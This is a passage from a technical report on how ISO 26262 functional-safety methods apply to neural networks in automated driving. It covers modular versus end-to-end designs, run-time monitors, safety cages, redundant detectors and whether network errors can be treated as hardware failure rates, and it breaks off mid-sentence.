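Developers don't assign each layer of a network its own function, although a diagram of the network looks like a hierarchical structure because each layer passes its results to the next. The interfaces between layers are not restricted either. VGG16 has two neighbouring layers of 4,096 neurons each, and every neuron in the second reads every output of the first, which makes about 16.8 million connections. Groß and colleagues advise developers to pass each unit only the signals it needs.

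In the wheel-speed network, the two hidden neurons do resemble cohesive components. One is active when the left wheel turns faster, the other when the right wheel does. But the following network computes the same function:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2 + 1)

y = 2·h1 − h2 + 1

For readings of 0.8 and 0.5, h1 is 0.3, h2 is 1.3, and y is 0.6 − 1.3 + 1 = 0.3. With the readings swapped, h1 is 0, h2 is 0.7, and y is again 0.3. Since both readings lie between 0 and 1, y equals |x1 − x2| for every permitted pair. Yet this network has no neuron for "right wheel faster", and its second neuron is active for almost every input.

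Training could produce either network, and retraining could replace one with the other. No test of the output would show the difference. If engineers had claimed in a safety case that the second neuron handles skids in which the right wheel turns faster, such a replacement would make the claim false without changing the network's behaviour. Salay and colleagues make this point about large networks. Even if engineers find units with distinct functions inside one, these emerged during training, and a slightly different training set can rearrange them arbitrarily.

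### The 2017 recommendation to keep learning inside components

For this reason, Salay and colleagues recommended in the conclusion of their 2017 paper that ISO 26262 allow machine learning only at the component level, with programmed code connecting the components. In the body of the paper, they say only that the standard should not encourage end-to-end use, in which one network maps sensor data directly to driving commands or a planned path.

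They argue that a stable division into components lets assessors understand a complex system and lets formal tools check it piece by piece. Suppose engineers have proved that a lane detector is never wrong by more than 10 cm, and that the planning software keeps the car in its lane whenever the detector's error is at most 10 cm. Together, these proofs show that the car stays in its lane. An end-to-end network has no interface between detection and planning where engineers could specify the 10 cm limit. It also has no separate units, so the methods that Part 6 lists for units could apply only to the entire driving function.

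Another of their reasons is that, according to a theoretical result they cite, an end-to-end network sometimes needs an exponentially larger training set than a system with a programmed architecture. As a rough illustration, suppose driving depends on five separate judgements with six possible answers each. Five separate networks need examples of 5 × 6 = 30 answers, while a single network that learns all five judgements at once might, in the worst case, need examples of all 6⁵ = 7,776 combinations.

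The ASIL rules add a burden that Salay and colleagues don't mention. ISO 26262 requires developers to build each component to the highest ASIL of any requirement allocated to it. In a modular system, a function that only makes the ride smoother can stay at a lower level if engineers show that it can't interfere with the brakes. In an end-to-end network, smooth driving and emergency braking depend on the same weights, so if braking is ASIL D, the team has to develop the whole network to ASIL D.

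The recommendation has a weakness, however, because a "component" can be any size. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that an overly complex component raises the same problems, and that in the extreme case the architecture consists of a single component. They rely on the principles of restricted size and strong cohesion to prevent this, but note that a network's opacity makes its complexity hard to judge. An assessor would have no accepted measure to justify rejecting a network as too complex.

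Other reviews avoid the issue by excluding end-to-end learning. Salay and Czarnecki expressly exclude it, as do Radlak and colleagues, who mapped the development of learned components to the documents that ISO 26262 requires. The published counts of usable methods therefore can't support a claim that an end-to-end network complies with Part 6.

### End-to-end networks in production cars

NVIDIA, which supplies computers and driving software to carmakers, describes both designs in its *Autonomous Vehicles Safety Report*. In the older one, more than 20 networks run alongside conventional algorithms. A perception module builds a model of the surroundings, a planning module finds and scores possible paths, and a control module turns the chosen path into steering and braking. This design matches what Salay and colleagues recommended. In the newer design, which NVIDIA calls AV 2.0, one unified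 model takes in the sensor data and produces the vehicle's path.

NVIDIA argues that the unified model avoids overcomplicated pipelines. Engineers do have fewer parts to coordinate, but supporters of modular systems mean something else by simplicity, which is that assessors have smaller parts to understand. The unified model also has an engineering advantage, since a separate perception module that passes on only a pedestrian's position may discard a glance that shows where the person is about to walk. However, Part 6 requires an architecture that people can comprehend and verify, and having fewer parts doesn't by itself provide that.

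The London company Wayve has built its business on end-to-end driving. Shirouzu reported for Reuters in July 2026 that Wayve had raised $2.8 billion from investors including NVIDIA, Mercedes-Benz and Nissan, and that its system would drive Stellantis robotaxis on Uber's network. Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan said in its announcement of Wayve's funding round that private buyers will be able to get cars with Wayve's software from 2027, starting with hands-off driving that the driver still supervises.

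The two companies present the safety of their networks differently. NVIDIA's software for the new Mercedes-Benz CLA uses an end-to-end system for the core driving and runs a classical system in parallel, which NVIDIA says adds redundancy and guardrails. The new S-Class also combines the two. NVIDIA's product page describes the classical half as a safety-certified perception and planning stack. The end-to-end half runs Alpamayo, a model that processes both images and language. The version released to researchers has 10 billion parameters, according to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles*.

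A diagram in a Chinese NVIDIA brochure shows a modular system running alongside the end-to-end model. The controls receive either a verified end-to-end plan or a fallback plan. This restores an architecture at the top level, with two large components whose interface to the controls is narrow because it carries only a planned path. Engineers could then allocate the most demanding safety requirements to the modular system, where the principles in Table 3 make sense. This solution works only if the modular system can catch the network's errors, and it leaves the inside of the network as opaque as before.

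Wayve's public statements promise more than they explain. In *Developing safe and scalable automated driving systems with end-to-end AI* (2025), a talk at an industry conference in Stuttgart, the company set out to show how it addresses safety without traditional rules-based methods. The funding announcement refers to a "safety-by-design architecture", but that label gives an assessor nothing to check. Innovate UK Business Connect describes a project involving Wayve that is developing assurance methods for AI in both separate components and fully end-to-end systems. These methods could eventually provide the evidence an assessor needs.

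TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, certified NVIDIA's operating system DriveOS 6.0 and its core development processes to ASIL D. An operating system is ordinary code, so certifying it does little to verify the weights of a network that runs on it. NVIDIA's safety report lists code inspection, reviews and structural testing among its software methods, but doesn't distinguish programs from trained networks, whose learned behaviour these methods hardly check.

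### Safety arguments divided by situation

In *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, Topan, Anand and colleagues give the fullest account of how NVIDIA intends to argue that its cars are safe. They set limits on how often the vehicle may fail and gather evidence from road tests, simulation and customers' cars. One example limit, for crossing unprotected intersections, is at most one serious conflict per 20,000 hours of supervised driving, counting only conflicts that drivers could not generally control. This requirement does not depend on the software's internal structure, so testers can check it equally well for a modular system and an end-to-end network.

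Another of their examples does depend on structure. For a car that drives without supervision, it allows one camera error every 10,000 hours about obstacles relevant to a lane change. Testers can count such errors only if the software outputs the obstacles it has detected. An end-to-end network may output only a path, and testers can't tell from a bad path whether the network missed a car or detected it and planned badly.

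Topan and colleagues also report that the testing company TÜV Rheinland assessed NVIDIA's unsupervised driving system against ISO 26262 and two related standards. The assessment covered the safety management plans and the verification and validation strategy. A safety case requires a sound plan, but the plan contains no evidence about how the finished network behaves.

The related standard on AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, doesn't provide the missing architecture either. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that the standard assumes engineers have already broken down the acceptable risk for the vehicle into performance targets for the AI component. The paper says this is not the case for cars that drive themselves but can ask the driver to take over. With an end-to-end network, there is little to break down, because one component has to meet nearly the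 whole target for the vehicle.

Researchers have begun to publish analyses for such systems. *UniSTPA* (2025) is a framework for analysing the hazards of end-to-end driving. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) builds a safety case for SimLingo, a research model that drives from camera images and can follow spoken-style instructions such as "turn left". The paper starts with a hazard analysis of what a dangerous instruction could lead to in nine situations, including intersections, lane changes, overtaking and reversing. It then presents two reusable patterns of argument, one for rejecting dangerous instructions and one for accepting safe ones.

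In a conventional safety case, engineers can divide the claim that a car is safe by component. Yu and colleagues divide much of it by driving situation instead, which works for a system with no internal components. Their safety case is easy to follow, but it lacks the main benefit of modularity, which is that proofs about parts such as a lane detector and a planner combine into a proof about the car. Good behaviour at intersections implies nothing about behaviour when reversing, and the list of nine situations may be incomplete. The case also applies only inside the driving simulator CARLA, so it shows how someone might organise an argument for a real car but does not provide one.

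Models of this kind can generate descriptions of their decisions in words. Such a description could serve as the missing interface between seeing and acting only if the path depends on it. Otherwise, it is only a justification of the kind that Salay and Czarnecki rule out as evidence.

### Looking for modules inside a trained network

Schwalbe and Schels, two engineers at the automotive supplier Continental, tried to recover modules from a network after training (*Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, 2020). They observe that the effort of a safety argument grows exponentially with a network's size. Splitting a network would then greatly reduce the work. For example, a network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ on/off combinations, but two halves with 150 neurons each have only 2¹⁵¹ in total. To benefit from this, engineers need to know what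 the values passing from one half to the other mean.

Schwalbe and Schels therefore look for human concepts, such as "foot" or "hairy", in the intermediate outputs of a layer. If a is the list of those outputs, they train a list of weights w and a threshold t so that

w · a > t

holds when the concept is present in the image and fails when it is absent. The list w is called a concept embedding. It describes a direction in the space of the layer's outputs, so a concept doesn't need a neuron to itself.

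The wheel-speed networks show why this is useful. The same search finds the concept "the right wheel is faster" in both networks, although they represent it differently after training. In the original network, the right wheel is faster exactly when h2 > 0, so w is (0, 1) and t is 0. In the alternative network, which has no neuron for this concept, the right wheel is faster exactly when h2 < 1, so w is (0, −1) and t is −1.

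Engineers could use such concepts in two ways. The first is to choose the relevant concepts and write formal rules about them, for example that a head usually belongs to a pedestrian or that pedestrians usually don't fly. A solver then checks the rules. If a rule fails, the engineers retrain the network with the counterexamples or with a penalty for breaking the rule. Schwalbe and Schels call this method "concept enforcement".

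The second use is modularisation. Engineers identify the concepts the network has learned, then prune it by deleting connections with small weights. They look for places where the remaining connections separate into a part that recognises concepts and a part that interprets them, and split the network there. They retrain the pieces if necessary, then carry out a simpler safety assessment of each one. For a driving network, the first piece might describe the surroundings and the second might plan the path. Schwalbe and Schmid (2020) sketched both uses as a plan for a doctoral thesis in *Concept Enforcement and Modularization for the ISO 26262 Safety Case*.

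The experiment by Schwalbe and Schels tested only the search for concepts. They trained a small network to sort images of 48 by 48 pixels into 15 classes of German traffic signs, with an accuracy of 98.2%. They then searched the output of its third convolutional layer for the digits on the five types of speed limit sign. The network could be expected to have learned these digits as concepts, because it has to distinguish them to read speed limits. The search used windows of 3 by 4 positions. A window had to be large enough to cover a whole digit, because the lower halves of a "3" and a "5" look the same.

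To score a concept embedding, they compared the area where it located the digit with the area where the digit really was:

overlap = shared area / total area covered by either

They added up the areas over all the test images and added 1 to the top and bottom of the fraction to avoid dividing by zero. A score of 1 means a perfect match. Their best training method averaged 0.473 over ten runs for the digit "3". Two areas of equal size would get that score if about 64% of each overlapped the other.

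The result depended heavily on how Schwalbe and Schels trained the embedding. The best method first trained it on a balanced set of windows with and without the digit. The same method scored only 0.094 without that step, and the best score for any method was 0.325. A low score may therefore mean that the search failed rather than that the network lacks the concept. This would be a problem in a safety case, because an assessor couldn't tell which was true. More encouragingly, they could set over half of the weights in each successful embedding to zero without making it worse, so the concept seems to involve a limited part of the layer.

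This is far from a safety case. Schwalbe and Schels did not prune or split the network, or verify a rule. They reported detailed scores for one digit, printed in a standard typeface on a flat sign, and left pedestrian detection for future work. Legs and heads vary far more than printed digits, and if an embedding misses a leg or head, a rule about that body part has the same gap as a rule that relies on a specification network.

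Enforcement is the more promising half of the proposal because it addresses the objection that Salay and colleagues raised in 2017. If developers require a network to output certain concepts during training, it will still output them after retraining, even if the rest of the network has changed. But the network can use other information alongside the concepts. To make the concepts a real interface, developers would have to block all other information passing between the two pieces, and the network might then miss pedestrians it had previously detected. Measuring that loss on a pedestrian detector would show whether the approach is practical, but the traffic sign experiment did not attempt this.

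## Can monitors and redundancy make up for a network that cannot be verified?

Engineers who can't inspect a network or split it into parts can still surround it with other software that detects its mistakes or limits their effects. The 2011 edition of Part 6 lists ten mechanisms for this in two tables, six for detecting errors and four for handling them. The 2018 edition reduces the tables to notes, but developers can still use the mechanisms. Salay and colleagues want the standard to require fault tolerance for learned components at high ASILs.

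Machine learning affects these methods less than any others in Part 6, because they deal with a component's inputs, outputs and the computer it runs on instead of its source code. The last column below shows whether Salay and Czarnecki think each mechanism needs a partial specification.

| Mechanism (2011 table) | Example for a pedestrian detector | Partial specification? |
|---|---|---|
| Range checks (4) | Reject a confidence above 1 | Not needed |
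| Plausibility check (4) | Reject a pedestrian 5 metres tall | Needed |
| Detection of data errors (4) | Notice that a stored weight has changed | Needed |
| External monitoring facility (4) | Check the detector's outputs on a separate computer | Needed |
| Control flow monitoring (4) | Confirm that the inference code runs its steps in order | Not needed |
| Diverse software design (4) | Compare detectors with different models or training data | Not needed |
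| Static recovery mechanism (5) | Repeat a calculation that failed | Not needed |
| Graceful degradation (5) | Slow down when the detector is unreliable | Not needed |
| Independent parallel redundancy (5) | Run a second, different detector at the same time | Not needed |
| Correcting codes for data (5) | Repair a flipped bit in a weight | Not needed |

The verdict on data errors seems too strict, since a checksum can reveal a changed weight without any rule about pedestrians.

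Many of these mechanisms are better at catching hardware faults than errors that come from training. AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and suppliers that standardises vehicle software, surveys similar mechanisms in its *Explanation of Error Handling on Application Level* (2024), but concentrates on random faults and leaves design faults to the development process. If a network misses a person in a wheelchair because of its training, repeating the calculation on the same image will normally give the same wrong answer. To catch that error, the car needs a different source of information or a rule that the wrong answer breaks.

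### A programmed safety envelope

Salay and Czarnecki's "safety envelope" replaces the safety requirement with a stricter one that engineers can specify completely. The car must avoid all objects, not just pedestrians. A programmed component finds objects with lidar or radar, and the planning software may choose only paths that avoid every object this component reports. The pedestrian detector runs in parallel and influences the choice among those paths, for example by making the car leave more room for a person than for a bin. If the detector misses someone, the car may pass too close but should not hit them.

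Salay and Czarnecki describe the aim as a guarantee of safety with a zero error rate, which is too much to expect, partly because radar sometimes registers a drink can as an obstacle and partly because people move. At 50 km/h, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s² takes about 2.5 seconds to stop. Someone walking at 1.5 m/s covers 3.7 metres in that time. A car that cannot distinguish people from other objects would therefore have to slow down for everything within 3.7 metres of its path, including lamp posts and parked cars. At 10 km/h, the distance shrinks to about 1.3 metres, so the design suits a slow shuttle much better than a car in city traffic.

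### A conservative rule when confidence is low

Engineers originally proposed the Simplex architecture for control systems. It uses a complex component most of the time and a simpler, safer one when the complex component can't be trusted. Salay and Czarnecki adapt it to the pedestrian detector, with their rule about a pedestrian's height as the fallback:

1. The network classifies an object and outputs its confidence in the answer.
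2. If the confidence is above a threshold, the car uses the network's answer.
3. If not, the car treats the object as a pedestrian if it is under 8 feet tall.

The following cases, with invented confidences and a threshold of 0.8, show what can happen.

| Object | Network's answer | Confidence | Answer the car uses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person half hidden by a van | Not a pedestrian | 0.50 | Pedestrian | The rule corrects the error |
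| Lorry, 12 feet tall | Pedestrian | 0.40 | Not a pedestrian | The rule corrects the error |
| Rubbish bin | Not a pedestrian | 0.60 | Pedestrian | The car slows needlessly |
| Person standing still | Statue | 0.95 | Statue | The car misses the person |

A higher threshold would correct more missed pedestrians but also make the car slow down for more bins. No threshold below 0.95 would help the person in the last row. The rule also applies only to objects the network reports, so another component has to find any person the network doesn't report.

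The design therefore depends on the network having low confidence when it is wrong. Developers often estimate confidence from how far an input lies from the boundary between two classes. Salay and Czarnecki warn that this estimate becomes less reliable for rare inputs, which include many of the dangerous ones. Borg and colleagues describe a remedy in which the fallback also takes over for any input that resembles too few training examples. Participants in their workshops imagined a monitor that would detect these inputs and switch the car to a "safe-track" without machine learning. But the monitor would need a reliable measure of how familiar an image is, and most measures may rate an image of a person in unusual clothing on an ordinary street as familiar.

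### Checking stated properties while the car drives

A run-time monitor checks each input and output against a partial specification. In Salay and Czarnecki's version, the monitor treats an output as unreliable if the input falls outside the specification's precondition, and reports an error if the output violates the postcondition. A monitor built to a high ASIL can then switch the function off and bring the car to a safe state. Unlike a proof, the check needs to cover only the inputs that occur.

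In the simulator study by Yang and Wang, such a monitor used less than 0.1% of the detector's processing time and less than 1 MB of memory. In one scene, glare from a low sun caused the network to miss a pedestrian for 12 frames in a row. The monitor detected the error because the network had been reporting the pedestrian and then stopped, although the pedestrian had not left the area. If the glare had been there from the start, the network might never have reported the pedestrian, and the monitor would have had no disappearance to detect.

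An output monitor can detect contradictions and sudden changes, but not a person whom the network has consistently missed. To detect that person, the monitor needs its own way of perceiving people, which is the problem developers used a network to solve.

The car also has to respond safely to an alarm. Yang and Wang suggest a controlled stop, a switch to a backup system, or a lower speed and a larger gap to the car in front. Each can cause a hazard if the alarm is false, especially a sudden stop on a clear motorway. Their monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenes, but the true rate could be as high as 3.6% per scene (at 95% confidence). If a scene represented a minute of driving, that rate would mean about two needless interventions an hour.

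### ASIL decomposition and the safety cage

Redundancy can also reduce the rigour each component needs. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains that developers may split a safety requirement into redundant requirements, each of which can achieve the safety goal on its own, and assign these to sufficiently independent components. The components can then have lower ASILs. For an ASIL D requirement, the permitted pairs are C and A, B and B, or D and QM (ordinary quality management).

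The last pair looks ideal for a neural network. In *Safe automotive software*, Heckemann, Gesell and colleagues (2011) proposed an architecture with "adaptive software safety cages" that engineers could verify formally. As Borg and colleagues describe it, a cage continuously monitors the sensor input and distinguishes a valid area of operation from an invalid one that can lead to hazards. If the complex function is about to enter the invalid area, the cage triggers a safe action, such as an emergency stop. Developers could build the complex function to ordinary quality rules and the simpler cage to a higher ASIL.

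How well this works depends on the hazard. Suppose the safety goal is that the car must never brake hard on an empty road. A cage can block any braking command from the pedestrian detector unless radar also detects something ahead. This rule is short, and engineers can test it or prove it correct without understanding the network. The rule still relies on the radar, but it doesn't require anyone to define a pedestrian.

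Suppose the goal is that the car must brake for pedestrians. Since each half of a decomposition must achieve the goal independently, the cage has to detect pedestrians without the network's help. If it does so by reacting to every object, it has the same weaknesses as the safety envelope. If it contains a second network, it is no longer simple, and at ASIL D that network needs all the evidence developers couldn't produce for the first one.

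The two goals also conflict. A cage that blocks braking unless the radar confirms the detection will sometimes block braking for a person the radar missed, while a cage that can brake on its own adds needless stops. Engineers have to analyse both hazards together, even if a separate cage for each would look adequate.

If the cage is rated D and the network QM, the safety argument depends almost entirely on the cage. ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline* says that developers must not use QM software for safety-related functions and must take special care when it shares a control unit with safety-related software. The network might make driving smoother, but the team couldn't rely on it for safety.

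Yang and Wang suggest a cheaper arrangement, in which a monitor developed to a lower level, such as ASIL B, supports a network responsible for an ASIL D function. With an ASIL B monitor, the network would also have to reach ASIL B under the pairs ISO 26262 permits for splitting an ASIL D requirement, so developers would still need to find substitutes for the Part 6 methods that don't work on the network.

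### Networks that fail on the same inputs

The remaining option is to use two or more different networks. Salay and colleagues suggest using pedestrian detectors with different models and training sets, so that a disagreement between them would reveal a possible failure. If each of two detectors misses one pedestrian in 100 and their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000 cases. If they miss exactly the same people, the pair still misses one in 100.

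Ordinary software has this problem too. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026), a paper about groups of AI agents that vote, cites classic studies in which separately written programs often failed on the same inputs. The programs shared a specification, and some inputs were difficult for all of them. Networks can also share training images and labelling mistakes. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) found that correlated errors were widespread, particularly among models with similar algorithms, training data or underlying foundation models (large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks).

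In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) measured how much the errors of different object detectors overlap. They recorded 2,000 images from a car's central camera in the CARLA simulator and ran five detectors of different designs on them. They counted missed objects, false detections and wrong labels as errors. The table shows the share of errors common to all the detectors in a group, calculated from their results.

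| Detectors | Images in which every detector made an error | Objects that every detector got wrong, average per image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.1% | 19.4% |
| 2 | 29.0% | 9.6% |
| 3 | 24.9% | 6.8% |
| 4 | 23.6% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 22.9% | 4.4% |

The errors were far from independent. At least one of the five detectors made an error in 46.8% of the images, so no detector can have had a higher error rate than that. The first one's rate was 31.1%. If the errors had been independent, all five detectors would have failed together in at most

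0.311 × 0.468⁴ ≈ 0.015

or 1.5% of the images. The measured share was about 15 times as high.

An image could count even if the detectors made different mistakes on it, so the last column is more relevant to safety. It shows that diversity helps, with most of the gain coming from the second detector. However, it probably overstates the benefit of larger groups. A false detection by one network increases the total number of objects but isn't a shared error, so adding a detector with many false detections can lower the percentage.

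Nagao and Machida also tested every pair of seven detectors. They conclude that different designs share fewer errors than similar ones, such as members of the YOLO family. The best pair, FCOS and SSD, shared errors on 7.1% of objects, compared with 15.6% for two YOLO versions. But the worst pair, at 15.8%, combined two different designs, SSD and a YOLO model. Different architectures alone therefore don't establish independence, so a team has to measure the shared errors.

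Using different camera positions reduced shared errors less than using different models. With one model and five cameras spaced 30 cm apart, all five results were wrong for 9.7% of objects, compared with 4.4% for five models and one camera. But glare or dirt on a shared camera affects all five models, and *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* notes that diversity doesn't remove common failures when every participant receives the same faulty evidence.

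Even when one detector is right, the car has to determine which one. Nagao and Machida tested three voting rules using mean average precision, the standard measure of detection accuracy. The best single detector scored 0.588. Majority voting among the five detectors scored 0.559, and accepting only unanimous detections scored 0.410. Accepting detections with at least two votes from a group of four detectors scored 0.609, higher than any single detector.

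Using disagreement as an alarm has a different drawback. In the two-detector system in the table, exactly one detector was right about 18% of objects. Many of those objects may have been too far away to matter, but a car that stopped at every disagreement would stop too often to be practical.

These results make it hard to justify splitting an ASIL D requirement between two networks at ASIL B. According to ISO, Part 9 of the standard covers both decomposition and the analysis of dependent failures. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* explains that if the components aren't independent enough, each redundant requirement keeps the original ASIL. Both networks would then have to meet ASIL D. An assessor deciding whether two detectors are independent enough would need to know how often both miss a pedestrian close to the car. Nagao and Machida's figures don't show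 this, because they count every type of object and error equally.

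## Should a network be assured like software or like hardware with a failure rate?

A figure such as one missed pedestrian in 10,000 helps an assessor only if the standard provides for failure rates. ISO 26262 does so in its part on hardware, so participants in the Swedish workshops asked whether developers could treat a network's misclassifications as hardware failures. If so, a network with a low enough error rate could be acceptable even though many of the Part 6 methods don't suit it.

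### What the hardware target covers

*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) defines random hardware failures and systematic failures. Random failures "can occur unpredictably during the lifetime of a hardware element" and follow a probability distribution. A systematic failure has a definite cause, and engineers can eliminate it only by changing something such as the design or the manufacturing process. Hardware can fail in both ways. A solder joint may crack in one car after eight years, while a badly designed circuit fails in every car under the same conditions. For software, ISO 26262 considers only systematic failures, because a program doesn't wear out.

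Texas Instruments (2020) describes random hardware faults as impossible to eliminate, because all electronics eventually fail. Part 5 of the standard therefore limits how often these faults may violate a safety goal. Infineon, a chipmaker, lists the targets from the 2018 edition as below 10⁻⁷ per hour at ASIL B and C and below 10⁻⁸ per hour at ASIL D, or fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours on average.

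ISO offers the figure as one possible source for a project's own target. Developers need such a target at ASIL C and D, according to In Compliance Magazine's *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics*, but they may use another method based on failure rate classes. The target is an average over the system's operational lifetime, as *Calculating Probability Metric for Random Hardware Failures (PMHF) in the New Version* (2018) explains, so the failure rate can exceed it at times.

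Engineers calculate the failure rate from the failure rates of the parts instead of measuring it on finished cars. Suppose a brake control unit has 500 parts, each of which fails once in 10⁹ hours on average. Together they fail 500 times in 10⁹ hours. If built-in diagnostics catch 99% of these failures in time, 5 dangerous failures per 10⁹ hours remain, or 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which meets the ASIL D target.

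ISO also states that Part 5 does not address the nominal performance of electronic systems. The calculated rate doesn't include cases where a camera works as designed but can't see through fog, or where a network misses a pedestrian while running on fault-free hardware. A developer who wants to apply the 10⁻⁸ figure to a network's errors therefore has to extend Part 5 beyond its scope.

### Every failed test, or an acceptable error rate

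According to Salay and Czarnecki, Part 6 requires developers to take every failed test seriously. This rule applies to a network only if the network counts as software. If it were a hardware component, a very low error rate would be acceptable. The software rule is stricter because programmers can eliminate every error on known inputs.

Developers can retrain a network until it gets the failed test images right, but those images then no longer provide independent evidence. At an error rate of 1%, each fresh set of 10,000 test images would give the team about 100 new failures to explain.

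Salay and Czarnecki do not apply the strict rule consistently either. Elsewhere in their report, they say the safety requirements and their ASIL determine a maximum acceptable error rate for the network, and that the architecture must deal with any excess. This is much closer to how Part 5 treats hardware, but they don't give a maximum rate for any ASIL.

IEC 61508, the parent standard of ISO 26262, gives statistics a larger role in software assurance. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it recommends probabilistic testing of software, and highly recommends it for validating software at SIL 4, the highest of its four safety integrity levels. The standard also notes that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

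### The case for a failure rate

In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, Braband and Schäbe (2020) argue for the hardware view. They regard machine learning as a form of statistics, similar to fitting a line through points but with far more complicated curves. Statisticians know how to estimate the error of a fitted curve, so they want assessors to check the model and reserve part of the permitted rate of dangerous random failures for its mistakes. If the control unit above uses 5 × 10⁻⁹ of the permitted 10⁻⁸ per hour, the other half could cover the network's mistakes.

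In response to the objection that functional safety requires predictable systems, Braband and Schäbe argue that a trained model inside a control system can be statistically predictable. Developers can estimate how many pedestrians it will miss without knowing which ones. IEC 61508 does not recommend AI for correcting faults at SIL 2 or above, and Braband and Schäbe agree that a control system that reconfigures itself after a fault would be unpredictable.

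Their worked example is a classifier that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measurement. The measurements of the left objects follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, and the classifier answers "right" above a threshold z. The share of left objects it gets wrong is

α = 1 − Φ((z − m)/σ)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If the threshold is 5.6 standard deviations above the mean, the classifier gets about one left object in 100 million wrong. But developers have to estimate m from a sample. If their estimate is half a standard deviation too low, the true distance is 5.1 and the error rate is about 16 times higher.

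Braband and Schäbe call the example academic because it assumes the true distribution is known. For a detector that takes images with thousands of pixels, nobody knows that distribution, and an extremely low error rate depends on the distribution's rarest cases. They also warn against simply counting errors, since some matter far more than others.

### The case against

*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* describes machine learning models as stochastic by nature and therefore subject to random errors. Training is stochastic, since it usually starts from random weights, but most finished networks are deterministic. The wheel-speed network with a first weight of 0.98 incorrectly outputs 0.284 for readings of 0.8 and 0.5 every time, in every car. Only a change to the weights can correct this error, so it is a systematic failure under the standard's definitions.

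A failure rate can still be meaningful for software. In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli pointed out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that any program is either right or wrong for each input. But the inputs arrive unpredictably, so the errors do too. The failure rate therefore describes the software in a particular environment, and it changes when that environment changes.

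In an invented example, a network dangerously misses a pedestrian once in 10⁹ hours in clear weather and once in 10⁶ hours in fog, so its failure rate is 1,000 times higher in fog.

| | Dangerous misses per hour | Share of driving, clear region | Share of driving, foggy region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 10⁻⁹ | 99% | 90% |
| Fog | 10⁻⁶ | 1% | 10% |
| Average rate per hour | | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |

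The network almost meets the ASIL D target in the clear region but, with the same weights, misses it by a factor of ten in the foggy region. These rates are averages over each region's weather. Even in the clear region, a driver who sets out in fog faces a failure rate 100 times the target.

Random hardware failures can also become more frequent in some conditions, such as heat, but a cracked joint in one car doesn't mean the next car has one. If a network fails to recognise people in a certain kind of raincoat, every car with those weights has the same problem, and they can all fail on the same rainy day. Redundancy also works differently, because a second copy of the network repeats the mistake.

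The calculation behind the hardware target doesn't work for a neural network either. Engineers can add up failure rates for resistors and chips because manufacturers have long experience with huge numbers of nearly identical parts. A network's weights have no individual failure rates to add up, so developers have to measure the error rate of the whole network. The question is then how much testing that would take.

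### How many hours the target takes to demonstrate

Suppose that dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ. The probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, testers need enough failure-free hours to make this probability 5% or less:

e^(−λT) ≤ 0.05, so T ≥ 3.0/λ

For a rate of 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, T is 3 × 10⁸ hours at 95% confidence. Ladkin's *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (2015) gives the same figure for SIL 4, and 4.6 × 10⁸ hours for 99% confidence. A fleet of 1,000 test cars, each driving ten hours a day, would take 82 years to reach 3 × 10⁸ hours. If the fleet had one dangerous failure in that time, it would need a total of about 4.7 × 10⁸ hours for the same confidence.

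More modest targets can feasibly be tested by driving. Showing that a system meets NVIDIA's example limit of one serious conflict per 20,000 hours of supervised driving would take 60,000 hours without one, which 100 cars could drive in 60 days.

Customers' cars accumulate hours much faster than test cars. A million cars driven for 300 hours each reach 3 × 10⁸ hours in a year. However, the carmaker gets this evidence only after selling the cars, and the evidence applies only to the weights those cars were running. Without a further argument, a retrained network starts again from zero hours.

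According to Ladkin, the calculation is valid only if the likelihood of failure stays constant, future inputs have exactly the same distribution as past ones, and someone has noticed and recorded every failure. He describes software whose developers assured the assessors that it did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended. A network could depend just as unexpectedly on a feature of the roads where the team tested it. If the network misses a pedestrian who then steps back onto the pavement, the test log may show no failure.

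Testing would still take too long if programmers fixed errors as they found them. Butler and Finelli examined test data for a program whose probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as its programmers removed six bugs. They extended this trend to an aircraft system with an allowed failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in ten hours. The programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. Such a trend is even less trustworthy for a network, because retraining can change every weight and may introduce new errors.

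A 1993 paper by Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion about testing and also examined other kinds of evidence. Looking back on it in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they argue that the limit on what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it. They reject the common reading that they had set a fixed limit, such as 10⁻⁴ failures per use.

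They also point out that good development practice is evidence that a program may contain no faults, but not direct evidence that its failure rate is below some number above zero. This distinction matters for Part 6. After careful reviews and proofs, an assessor can reasonably believe that a short braking routine is perfect, in which case its failure rate is zero and nobody needs 3 × 10⁸ hours of driving to demonstrate it. A network that has already failed some of its tests is known to be imperfect, so the team has to show how often it fails, which rigorous development alone can't do.

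### Why an error rate per image is not a rate per hour

Developers usually measure a network's errors per image, while the hardware target is per hour. Butler and Finelli give a formula for converting one into the other. If a program handles K inputs per hour and fails on each with probability p, the probability of at least one failure in t hours is

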